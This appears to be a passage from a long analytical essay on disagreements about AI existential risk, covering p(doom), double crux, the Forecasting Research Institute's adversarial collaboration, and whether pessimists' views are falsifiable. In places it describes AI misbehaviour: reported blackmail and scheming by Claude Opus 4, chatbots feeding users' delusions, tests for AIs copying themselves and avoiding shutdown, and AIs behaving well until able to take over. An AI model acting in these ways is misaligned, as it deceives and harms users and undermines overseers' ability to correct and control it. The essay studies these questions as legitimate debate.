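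Yudkowsky's question is vague, but it gets people to talk about causes, and the one person who answered it directly gave more information than a p(doom) would have. If AGI requires systems many times larger than today's, this commenter would want a permanent global halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If someone could build AGI for less than $50 million using a few simple ideas, perhaps no policy would be enough. The answer therefore depends on how much AGI costs to build, which people can investigate.

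### Near-certainty without a number

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, also declines to give a p(doom), but he does so because he isn't particularly confident in his answer. Yudkowsky can't give that reason. One commenter who thought it reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover was puzzled by Yudkowsky's objection, because the commenter considered him very opinionated on the subject and overconfident.

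His reluctance dates back to at least 2008, when he advised people, in most cases, not to produce numerical-looking probabilities by non-numerical methods. When a user called Orthonormal traced the fashion for p(doom) to his 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which discussed humanity's chances in terms of log-odds, he replied that the post was about changing the log-odds and never gave an absolute number.

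Odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds of survival adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the odds rise from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 or from 1:2 to 1:1. Someone can therefore judge that a plan doubles the odds of survival without knowing what those odds are.

But Yudkowsky does use rough numbers when he needs them, such as the 99.5% that Kraus mentions. In *AGI Ruin* he says the default outcome would kill everyone "with probability roughly 1".

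A person can be nearly certain of something without having a number for it. Someone who is sure that the bank is closed on Christmas Day doesn't have to decide between 98% and 99.9%. However, "almost certainly" still excludes 60%, and it limits what else the person can consistently believe. If a pessimist grants a 20% chance that ordinary training will make superhuman AI safe, and agrees that people would then survive, the pessimist's probability of doom can't be above 80%. A critic can point this out without knowing the pessimist's exact probability of doom.

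Declining to choose between 95% and 99.9% is therefore reasonable, though the difference sometimes matters. The chance of survival is 50 times higher at 95% than at 99.9%, which could affect whether someone thinks a long-shot plan is worth trying. But "nearly certain" would mean nothing if someone declined to accept any range at all.

Critics also need to ask what someone is nearly certain of. The post on p(doom) recommends separating the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall chance of doom. Someone who puts the first at 99%, thinks there is a 60% chance that people will do this, and sees no other risk has an overall p(doom) of about 59%. A commenter also worried about this separation, because developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, and readers may mistake the higher number for a forecast.

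### Double crux

These objections don't apply to cruxes, since a person can say what would change their mind without giving a probability. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes how two people can look for a claim that they disagree about and that is crucial to both of their views. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed the method with contributions from several people. Sabien called his explanation more of a folk recipe than a finished procedure.

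Suppose two cousins own a summer house and disagree about whether to keep it. They first turn this into a definite question, such as whether to sell this year. Each then looks for a claim that would change their mind. Clara wants to sell, but would keep the house if she thought the roof would last another ten years. David wants to keep it, but would sell if he thought the roof wouldn't last that long. They disagree about the roof, so its condition is a double crux. They can now ask a roofer, or repeat the process to find out why they disagree about it.

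The method works less well when someone has several reasons that would each be enough. If Clara also hates the neighbors and needs the money, a good roof won't change her mind, and neither will friendlier neighbors. A pessimist who sees many routes to doom is in a similar position. In his 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Such a person might have no single crux, unless the reasons share a cause. Soares thinks they do, and he blames humanity's general incompetence.

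Near-certainty also makes cruxes harder to find. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, a public request for people's lists, defines a crux as a claim that someone thinks has a 5% to 95% chance of being true, and that would shift their p(doom) by at least 5% depending on the answer. If that means five percentage points, people who are close enough to certain of doom can't have any cruxes.

Suppose a person's p(doom) is 99.9% and they give some hopeful claim a 5% chance. Even if doom is certain when the claim is false, their p(doom) when it is true must be at least 98%, because 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.999. The claim can shift their estimate by at most two points, and a more likely claim can shift it by even less. Nobody above 99.75% can have a crux under this definition, and neither can a skeptic below 0.25%. Both could still name an unlikely discovery that would change their minds, so it would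 be better to ask them for that.

People who answered the request gave quite different lists. One reader gave six claims, each with a confidence between 75% and 95%, and described what would follow if each were false. This reader was 75% confident that people have no good plan for a period when powerful AI is widely available, and said their p(doom) would drop a lot if international coordination turned out to be easy. Another reader said that some estimates are low only because people don't look past the first few years after AGI. People with different estimates may not disagree about AI at all, so they would need to agree on a time period before looking for a crux.

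### What Yudkowsky and Soares do with cruxes

Yudkowsky's clearest complaint in this area, which Shah ran into, is that people present one of his arguments as the main one. It appears at the start of the transcript of his debate with Ngo. He explains there that people used to get stuck on orthogonality, instrumental convergence, or whether superintelligence was possible at all, while most people around Open Philanthropy now get stuck on other things. He wanted readers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is" because he objects to having the other person's crux treated as his own.

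In the debate, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether it would be a crux for him if people could build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if someone showed him that problems he thought required a search for high-scoring actions could be solved without one. A reader complained that he should have said yes or no. Another took the answer as a yes with an explanation, and thought this was more useful than a bare yes because Ngo's word "agentic" was unclear.

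The second reading seems better, since Yudkowsky named a finding that would contradict his model. But he didn't say how much that finding would lower his estimate of doom, so Ngo got only part of what he had asked for. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he often looks for a step in the other person's plan that they don't realize is hard, which amounts to looking for their crux.

Soares searched for cruxes more thoroughly in late 2022 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarized their exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares reviewed the whole summary. They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to take over, seeks things useful for almost any goal, such as resources, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously unintended acts, such as releasing a bioweapon. They disagreed about whether developers could train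 an AI to do important alignment research without making it dangerous in this way.

To make the disagreement more definite, they discussed an imaginary training process Karnofsky chose because he thought it relatively safe. Developers train a version of GPT-3 about a thousand times larger to predict text, then use about ten rounds of reward-based training to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher. If this had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think people might get lucky with more realistic methods, but if the chance were 10% or less, he would think people needed a major advance.

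As in the conversation with Shah, Soares expected an AI to learn general problem-solving more easily than human values. To do research beyond its training data, it would have to learn habits such as reconsidering its goals, gaining more options and removing obstacles. These habits would probably make it dangerous before it had learned to avoid terrible acts in very strange situations. The AI tends to correct mistakes in these habits because it notices when it isn't gaining options, but nothing similar corrects its values.

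Soares was about 85% confident on this point. If that leaves a 15% chance of a safe result, it falls between Karnofsky's two thresholds, so adopting Soares's number wouldn't clearly have led Karnofsky to agree with him. Karnofsky changed his views somewhat but still thought the danger much less likely than Soares did. He guessed that this was one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky, along with how likely AI is to suddenly become far more capable than the people supervising it.

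There is little evidence that MIRI writers refuse to discuss cruxes in general. Soares helped narrow a dispute about alignment to one training process and gave a number, and Bensinger wrote his premises partly so that readers could say which ones they wanted to examine. Yudkowsky objects to people treating one reply as the center of his view, which is much narrower than objecting to cruxes.

### Wentworth's delta

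John Wentworth, who had earlier defended asking people for detailed, consistent stories about the future, doesn't naturally think in terms of cruxes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he proposes looking for a "delta" instead. He imagines that two people's beliefs come from computer programs that are identical except for one setting, which is 5 in the first program and 0.3 in the second. That difference may lead the programs to different answers on many questions. The delta is the one setting, or the few settings, that would remove most of the other differences if changed to match.

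For example, two epidemiologists might use the same model of a new disease but disagree about whether cases grow by 10% or 30% a week. After 20 weeks, the first expects about 7 times as many cases as at the start and the second expects 190 times. They will also disagree about deaths, school closures and hospital beds. If the second learns that the hospitals will have enough beds, she may just conclude that the government will build more and still expect a disaster, so her prediction about beds isn't a crux. Their crux is the growth rate, but people who argue about one prediction at a time may never get to it.

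Wentworth's best guess is that he differs from Yudkowsky over the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds studying the same world will end up with many of the same concepts. Yudkowsky claims in his item 33 that an AI's concepts will be utterly alien. Wentworth argues that if this is right, nobody can reliably tell an AI to follow instructions, because the AI has no good equivalent for what the instructions mean. An AI that cared about keeping "humans" around might replace people with something that fits its own idea of a human. Wentworth would find a 99% chance of doom entirely reasonable in such a world.

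He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right about this. That possibility alone adds about 10 to 20 percentage points to his own estimate of the chance of doom. If Yudkowsky is wrong, people can translate most human concepts into the AI's own terms, and many approaches to alignment become possible again. This one disagreement about concepts therefore leads to disagreements about interpretability, following instructions, accepting correction and much else.

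Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects an AI to share some human concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, but not concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. "Easy to understand" is an example, since an AI may have nothing like human effort. He thinks human values and corrigibility depend heavily on such concepts. But he guessed that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that present methods can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if it has the right concepts.

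Wentworth disagreed, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. His hopes mostly depend on other techniques. Yudkowsky's guess may describe his disagreement with many other optimists, but it doesn't explain why Wentworth is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. The two knew each other's work and were both willing to look for the source of their disagreement, but they still disagreed about what it was.

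Another commenter argued that the change of setting that makes alignment hopeless would also make the AI less dangerous, at least for a while. An AI whose concepts have nothing in common with ours couldn't understand human science books, so it would have to work out science for itself, which would take time and experiments. It would also be bad at manipulating people. This objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky's actual view, since he expects the AI to share concepts like electrons. But it is a good reason to trace the effects of a changed setting through the whole model, including effects that weaken the case for doom.

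### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* is the best test of whether cruxes can resolve the disagreement. It followed a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters argued about threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there, with incentives to share good arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. For the new project, the institute recruited people who strongly disagreed about AI and had them look for the reasons.

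Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and the other two were experts in the field. All 11 concerned participants were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

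They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also proposed cruxes, which were questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates as much as possible.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
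| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Median chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate fell, but many participants said the arguments weren't the reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk began to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

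One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics mostly weren't persuaded by theory but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without one. For the pair of participants the institute treated as typical, learning the answer would be expected to shrink their disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

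The arithmetic makes large effects unlikely, so this isn't necessarily a failure. A consistent person's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they would have after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. They therefore can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, and they can expect the other person's to do so only if the two disagree about how the question will turn out.

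In the institute's example of a fairly informative question, a skeptic puts the probability of doom at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. The skeptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Suppose a concerned person, whose probability of doom is 25%, thinks the event is 80% likely. That person expects the skeptic's estimate to average 0.8 × 3.37 + 0.2 × 0.41, or about 2.8%. The expected gap shrinks by less than two points out of 24, even though the event would more than triple the skeptic's estimate. The institute also notes that if one question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

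Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but the institute didn't measure how the questions were related, so nobody can say how much. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs seeking power. Answers that would change one group's views would often not change the other's.

The project did find cruxes in the ordinary sense. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything relevant, how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Few of these questions will have clear answers by 2030. More general differences lay behind these disagreements. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the fact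 that the arrival of more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by analyzing arguments that supporters and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that they disagree mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morality. This kind of analysis takes much less work than an eight-week collaboration, but it doesn't identify which claims would change a particular speaker's mind.

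For the pessimists, the main limitation of the institute's project is that the median concerned participant put the probability of doom at 25%, far below Yudkowsky's estimate. The project therefore tested whether worried people can change the minds of people who aren't worried. It provides little evidence about what would change the mind of someone who is nearly certain of doom.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the question because it quickly reveals a disagreement that two people can then apply double crux to. But it also assumes that someone at an AI company who answers below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments, or may be "dumb in some ways". The survey of experts gives this some support, since those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. The institute's skeptics, however, knew the arguments well enough to summarize them and were still at about 0.1%, which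 counts against treating a low answer as a sign of ignorance. Dismissing them because of their number would be using it as the badge that Yudkowsky complains about.

### Is there a correct probability to find?

According to two arguments from 2026, some of the disagreement comes from the question itself. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. If you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but that number alone doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

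Lohn proposes dividing a person's confidence into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability depends only on the ratio of evidence for to evidence against. The concerned group's 25% could come from 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or from 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The skeptics and the concerned group could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe, and their probabilities could differ by a factor of 250 only because the skeptics see much more evidence against it.

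The scheme could also apply to near-certainty. A p(doom) of 99% might mean 0.99 for and 0.01 against, or 0.0099 for, 0.0001 against and 0.99 assigned to ignorance. Yudkowsky clearly means something closer to the first. But the scheme has trouble when people combine their answers. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe and assign the rest to ignorance, their combined confidence is 32%. If they assign the rest to evidence against it, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn admits that no rule is always best and that some produce strange results.

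In the same year, a writer on LessWrong argued that the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe isn't "canonical". A probability is canonical if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, although nobody has seen such an impact, because everyone uses the same physics and each new observation of an orbit narrows the estimate. With AI, people disagree about which mechanisms matter.

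The writer compares frameworks to programming languages. A program that is short in one language may be very long in another, and a theory that is simple in one framework may be complicated in another. Careful reasoners give simpler theories a higher starting probability, so two ideal reasoners with different frameworks could start with very different probabilities for the same theory.

Evidence would normally bring two people who disagree closer together. Suppose one gives a high-risk theory of AI 90% and the other gives it 10%. Observations that are ten times as likely on that theory as on its rival would raise them to about 99% and 53%. But if both theories predict the observations equally well, the two people stay at 90% and 10%. The writer thinks this is roughly the situation before any catastrophe, since another year of progress without one fits both theories. The same news may sometimes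 push the two people in opposite directions.

A commenter objected that people arguing about doom constantly appeal to algorithms, economics and politics, which they can study now. The writer answered that this evidence helps only if the rival theories make different predictions about it. That is correct, but the essay mostly assumes, without checking, that they don't. The theories seem to differ at least a little about the near future. Christiano told Yudkowsky that stronger language models of a certain kind would be weak evidence against his view of when an AI with its own aims appears.

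Existential risk is often defined to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The writer's other argument is that nobody can confirm in a finite time that such a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. This is a problem for broad definitions of doom, but hardly for Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die.

If the essay is right, neither pessimists at 99% nor skeptics at 0.1% can claim that the evidence alone forces every reasonable person to their estimate. Each person may still have a probability, but it will depend partly on the framework they started with. The essay recommends that rival camps agree in advance on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way each event should move their estimates. METR's tests of dangerous abilities come close to this, because both of the institute's groups said they would change their estimates in response.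 The changes would be very small, though, so an agreed sign of danger can be a real crux and still leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

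## The charge that the view cannot be tested

Asking pessimists for numbers or cruxes is one way to find out what would count against their view. Some critics call the view unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing people might observe would count against it.

Critics who say the view cannot be tested may mean that no observation could ever count against it, that such observations will come only when it is too late to act on them, or that pessimists never state any part of the view clearly enough for others to test that part on its own. One of these charges could apply to a pessimist even if another does not.

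### What the theory had predicted by 2021

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo asked which successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent gives each outcome a value, weighs it by how likely the outcome is, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI able to solve hard new problems will work roughly like this, and will therefore look for ways around whatever blocks its goals, including people. Ngo thought that if the theory supports such strong claims about AIs nobody has built, it should also have implications for things people can already check.

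Yudkowsky said that expected utility theory doesn't often make new predictions, because people have usually noticed its consequences before anyone derives them. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. He argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, even if a skeptic will say that everybody already knew it. If evolution hadn't shaped what organisms want, they might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another.

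Ngo answered that any theory can be made to fit what people already know. People tend to overestimate how much past data supports an elegant theory that fits it. He thought that predicting things in advance was about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and humans, and people have already seen both. He added that anyone who modestly declines to draw conclusions from them will end up relying on some unstated theory instead. Ngo thought that having so little data made it more serious that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about that data.

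Yudkowsky is right that old observations can support a theory. In 1915, Einstein explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists still count this as strong evidence for his theory. But Einstein's theory gives the exact size of the drift, whereas almost any theory of behavior allows for people wanting some things more than others.

Yudkowsky also said that he is very confident when a detailed formal theory has made correct predictions in advance. Otherwise he says that it "sure looks like X" and stays on the lookout for a miracle. By this rule, expected utility theory alone shouldn't make him nearly certain of doom. Yet earlier in the conversation he had put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one. He may have other reasons for his confidence, such as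 the number of things that have to go right, but those reasons need their own support.

John Wentworth later supplied the kind of prediction Ngo had wanted, using bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one substance, A, into another, B, and also turn B back into A, depending on which is scarce. Wentworth predicted that it would not do both at once, because that would waste energy. More generally, he predicted that at any moment it should be possible to assign a value to every substance, and to energy, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

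Suppose a cell can turn A into B or B into A, and each conversion uses one unit of energy. If the cell turns A into B, B must be worth at least as much as A plus the energy. If it also turns B into A, A must be worth at least as much as B plus the energy. Both can be true only if energy is worthless, so no set of values in which energy is worth something fits a cell that does both at once. Wentworth made a similar prediction about reserves such as fat, whose value should be an average over the environments the organism might meet next.

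He hadn't seen any experiments on this, so he counted it as an advance prediction. If biologists found a cell that broke the rule, he would expect the apparent waste to serve some purpose they hadn't understood. If they looked for one and found none, he would call that "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

So the theory can be proved wrong by a test, but it could be right about bacteria and still not describe the AIs that companies train. Another participant pointed out that even addition, which nobody can imagine being false, is the wrong tool for some problems, and that anyone who applies a theory to a new subject has to justify doing so. The pessimists most need to test whether training produces AIs that pursue goals in this way, and whether those goals would let people survive.

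### Predicting the end but not the way there

Matthew Barnett made the charge more bluntly in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's plans for communicating with the public. He wrote that MIRI researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions" about what will happen before doom. He argued that anyone whose model of the world supports such sweeping claims should also be able to predict something new about the years before, so that others can check the model. Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development.

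Yudkowsky answers such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Other commenters gave examples where Yudkowsky's answer holds. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Similarly, a person playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

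In both examples, people are confident about the outcome because they have checked similar predictions before, whereas the prediction of doom has not been checked in this way. Physicists know an atom's half-life because they have measured the decay of huge numbers of atoms like it, and people trust Stockfish because it has won so many games. Barnett added that the chess comparison assumes that humans are in a contest with an AI that wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone.

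Another commenter suggested a reasonable standard, under which pessimists should be able to predict something about earlier AIs, but critics can't demand a prediction about everything. People who forecast the climate in 2100 don't have to forecast tomorrow's weather, but they nearly always have something to say about the climate in 2040 and 2070. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then, though perhaps not what color it is.

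Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought critics were forgetting a prediction that had come true. As he told it, MIRI said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and nearly everyone else denied both claims. Once there was enough evidence for the first claim, the others accepted it and complained that the second was unfalsifiable. His account is somewhat unfair to the critics, because someone can be right about the arrival of a technology and wrong about its effects. But it shows that one part of the view was open to evidence.

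A participant in the same discussion went back to MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and listed predictions it seemed to imply, including that an AI can get money, be charismatic, and prove the Riemann hypothesis. The last came true in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The participant thought the predictions had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable. A claim that an AI *can* do something has no deadline, so if the Claude of 2025 had had no charisma, a later AI could still have had it.

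### Evidence from today's AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave critics a single text to examine. It starts from the idea that companies grow AIs rather than craft them. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside an AI, but they don't choose the numbers, and nobody can read them well enough to know what the AI wants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training therefore gives an AI drives that only resemble what its makers intended. They say the difference may be harmless in a weak AI but would be fatal in a superintelligence, so they call for a worldwide halt.

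Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that if this theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They ask what the theory predicts about earlier systems, rather than demanding to see a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AIs every day, in many situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors think the theory "would most naturally predict" such plots.

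This remark is hard to reconcile with their title. If the theory predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting, it is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. If it predicts nothing about today's AIs, their good behavior can't count against it. The essay is more consistent where it argues that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new fact only afterwards, either by reinterpreting their earlier claims or by relying on claims vague enough to fit anything.

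S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, argued that no one should expect such plots yet. S.K.'s reasoning was that no known AI can survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of this answer in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he imagined AIs becoming safer as they got smarter, until one became smart enough to turn on people. Kokotajlo quoted the passage to Barnett in another exchange. Barnett replied that Bostrom's main example was an AI that behaves well as part of a plan to seize power, and that language models don't seem to be doing that. Kokotajlo pointed to a second example, in which an AI honestly tries to please its sponsor until it realizes that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. At least one prominent writer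 on AI risk had therefore said before the chatbots appeared that weak AIs might behave well, so pessimists didn't invent this explanation after the fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from current AIs. In an online appendix to the book, they list six kinds of bad behavior that they say are just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are rare and thoroughly human. S.K. thinks at least one quirk isn't human, because several models have developed a fascination with spirals that nobody can explain. S.K. also doubts that it would be very reassuring if AIs had human drives, since those drives didn't stop Germans from supporting the Nazis.

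A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on another forum went further and called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because if a single human became superintelligent, that person's selfish wishes might be enough to cause a disaster. This makes the pessimists' conclusion depend less on the theory of alien drives, so it matters less whether the six examples support that theory.

### How much good behavior should count

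By Bayes' rule, the odds on a view after such evidence are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the view is true and divided by its probability if the rival view is true. Suppose a pessimist is 95% sure of doom, which is odds of 19 to 1, and thinks that weak AIs have a 90% chance of behaving safely if doom is coming and are certain to if the rival view is true. If the AIs do behave safely, the odds fall to 19 × 0.9, or 17.1 to 1, so the pessimist should lower their probability of doom only slightly, to about 94.5%.

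The same observation would have to be only about 5% likely on the pessimists' view to bring the pessimist down to 50%. Roughly, S.K. and the founders of Mechanize disagree about how likely it is on that view. Two or three years of good behavior are strong evidence against the pessimists if AIs with bad goals would usually give themselves away while still weak, but little evidence if weak AIs have nothing to gain from an attack.

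Waiting for more well-behaved AIs may not help. If each new generation were an independent test with the same 90% chance of good behavior, it would take 28 good generations in a row to lower the pessimist's estimate of doom to about 50%. But if AIs behave well because they are weak, the first success makes the next one nearly certain, and later generations add very little evidence. An optimist who counts every harmless chatbot as separate evidence is then counting mostly the same evidence again.

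In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, nobody should have expected a catastrophe yet on either view, and the absence of one does little to show which is right. METR's review isn't evidence for near-certain doom either. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which falls well short of finding that the models would kill people if they could.

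Under Bayes' rule, bad behavior also supports the pessimists' view only to the extent that it is more likely on that view than on the rival view. If some kind of bad behavior has a 10% chance on the pessimists' view and a 5% chance on the rival view, seeing it doubles the pessimists' odds to 38 to 1, a probability of about 97.4%. If it has a 10% chance on both views, the odds don't change.

It also matters which rival view people have in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the idea that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and his co-authors prefer the theory that AIs have human-like drives, including bad ones. Suppose someone starts out undecided between the three and then sees the six kinds of bad behavior. With made-up probabilities, the result could look like this:

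| Theory | Before | Chance of such behavior if the theory is true | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIs have alien drives | 33% | 60% | 40% |
| It is easy to make AIs nice | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| AIs have human-like drives | 33% | 80% | 53% |

With these numbers, the evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but their critics can correctly say that it supports another theory more.

The critics also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior as evidence while dismissing good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies keep training them until they act friendly. It is reasonable to treat the two kinds of behavior differently. An employer learns little from politeness at a job interview, because nearly every applicant is polite, but learns a lot from rudeness. In the example with 10% and 5%, seeing the bad behavior raises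 the pessimist's estimate from 95% to 97.4%, while not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 94.7%.

The rule forbids counting one and giving the other no weight. A reader who liked the Mechanize essay was "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky and Soares would have held the same view if none of their examples had happened. If that is true, the examples can't be among their reasons for the view.

Barnett and his co-authors offer their own comparison, to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might want to poison everyone, and many possible goals would lead someone to share cookies, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence. The comparison depends on long experience, which shows that coworkers rarely poison people. Nobody has such experience with superhuman AIs to base a starting probability on, so pessimists need to get their high one from theory.

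In the discussion of Barnett's 2024 comment, Alex Turner drew another conclusion from Bayes' rule. If MIRI writers have become more confident because of what they observed, then different observations would have made them less confident, so their view was falsifiable all along. Someone replied that people can also learn by thinking, as when a mathematician finds a proof without observing anything new. That is true, but it applies only to confidence that came from thinking. Turner's point still applies to anyone who cites a chatbot's recent misbehavior as a further reason for pessimism.

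### Tests that come too late

At least one observation would refute the pessimists' view. Soares told Spencer Greenberg in the podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that building superhuman AI soon with "anything remotely like modern methods" would be a death sentence. If a company does this and people are still alive generations later, he was wrong.

Pessimists could lose this advantage by changing a definition. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one of the book's reviewers, Max Harms writes that the "It" in the book's title is "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". If people survived the first superintelligence, someone using that definition could say that it must have been aligned and so didn't count. The title would then be nearly true by definition, and the claim worth testing would be that present methods produce such an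 AI.

The more serious charge is that the test comes too late. Greenberg asked Soares why people shouldn't be encouraged that GPT-5 is much better behaved than GPT-3. Soares answered by imagining an observer of early humans with two theories about them. One is that humans care about having descendants. The other is that they care about things that merely tend to lead to descendants, and will one day invent birth control. Under both theories, smarter humans will have more children for now. Soares said that people would likewise see helpful AIs today whether training gives AIs the right goals or only goals that overlap with them, so the AIs' good behavior is "not evidence either way".

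Strictly, that holds only if both theories make the helpfulness equally likely. But Soares also said to look where the theories' predictions differ, and he thinks strange failures are a good place to do so. For example, if someone asks a chatbot what to tell a person who shows signs of psychosis, it answers that the person should get some sleep. In an actual conversation with such a person, it may encourage the delusion.

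Two engineers might disagree about whether a rope bridge will hold a truck. Both expect it to hold people on foot, so years of safe crossings won't settle the argument. But if one of them thinks the ropes are rotten, they can measure how far the ropes stretch under fifty walkers. Soares's chatbot example offers a similar test, and the result should be able to count for or against his view. If developers closed the gap between what chatbots say they should do and what they do, even in situations very unlike their training, that would be some evidence against him.

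Harms explains why good results on weaker AIs might not be enough. An AI that can't take over the world may avoid thinking about it because such thoughts are useless to it, so the first one that could succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. He isn't sure this will happen and says his argument doesn't depend on it. He compares the situation to having one chance to deflect an asteroid that was detected late. People may have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but if the attempt fails, nobody gets to try again. On his reading, Yudkowsky considers current alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant.

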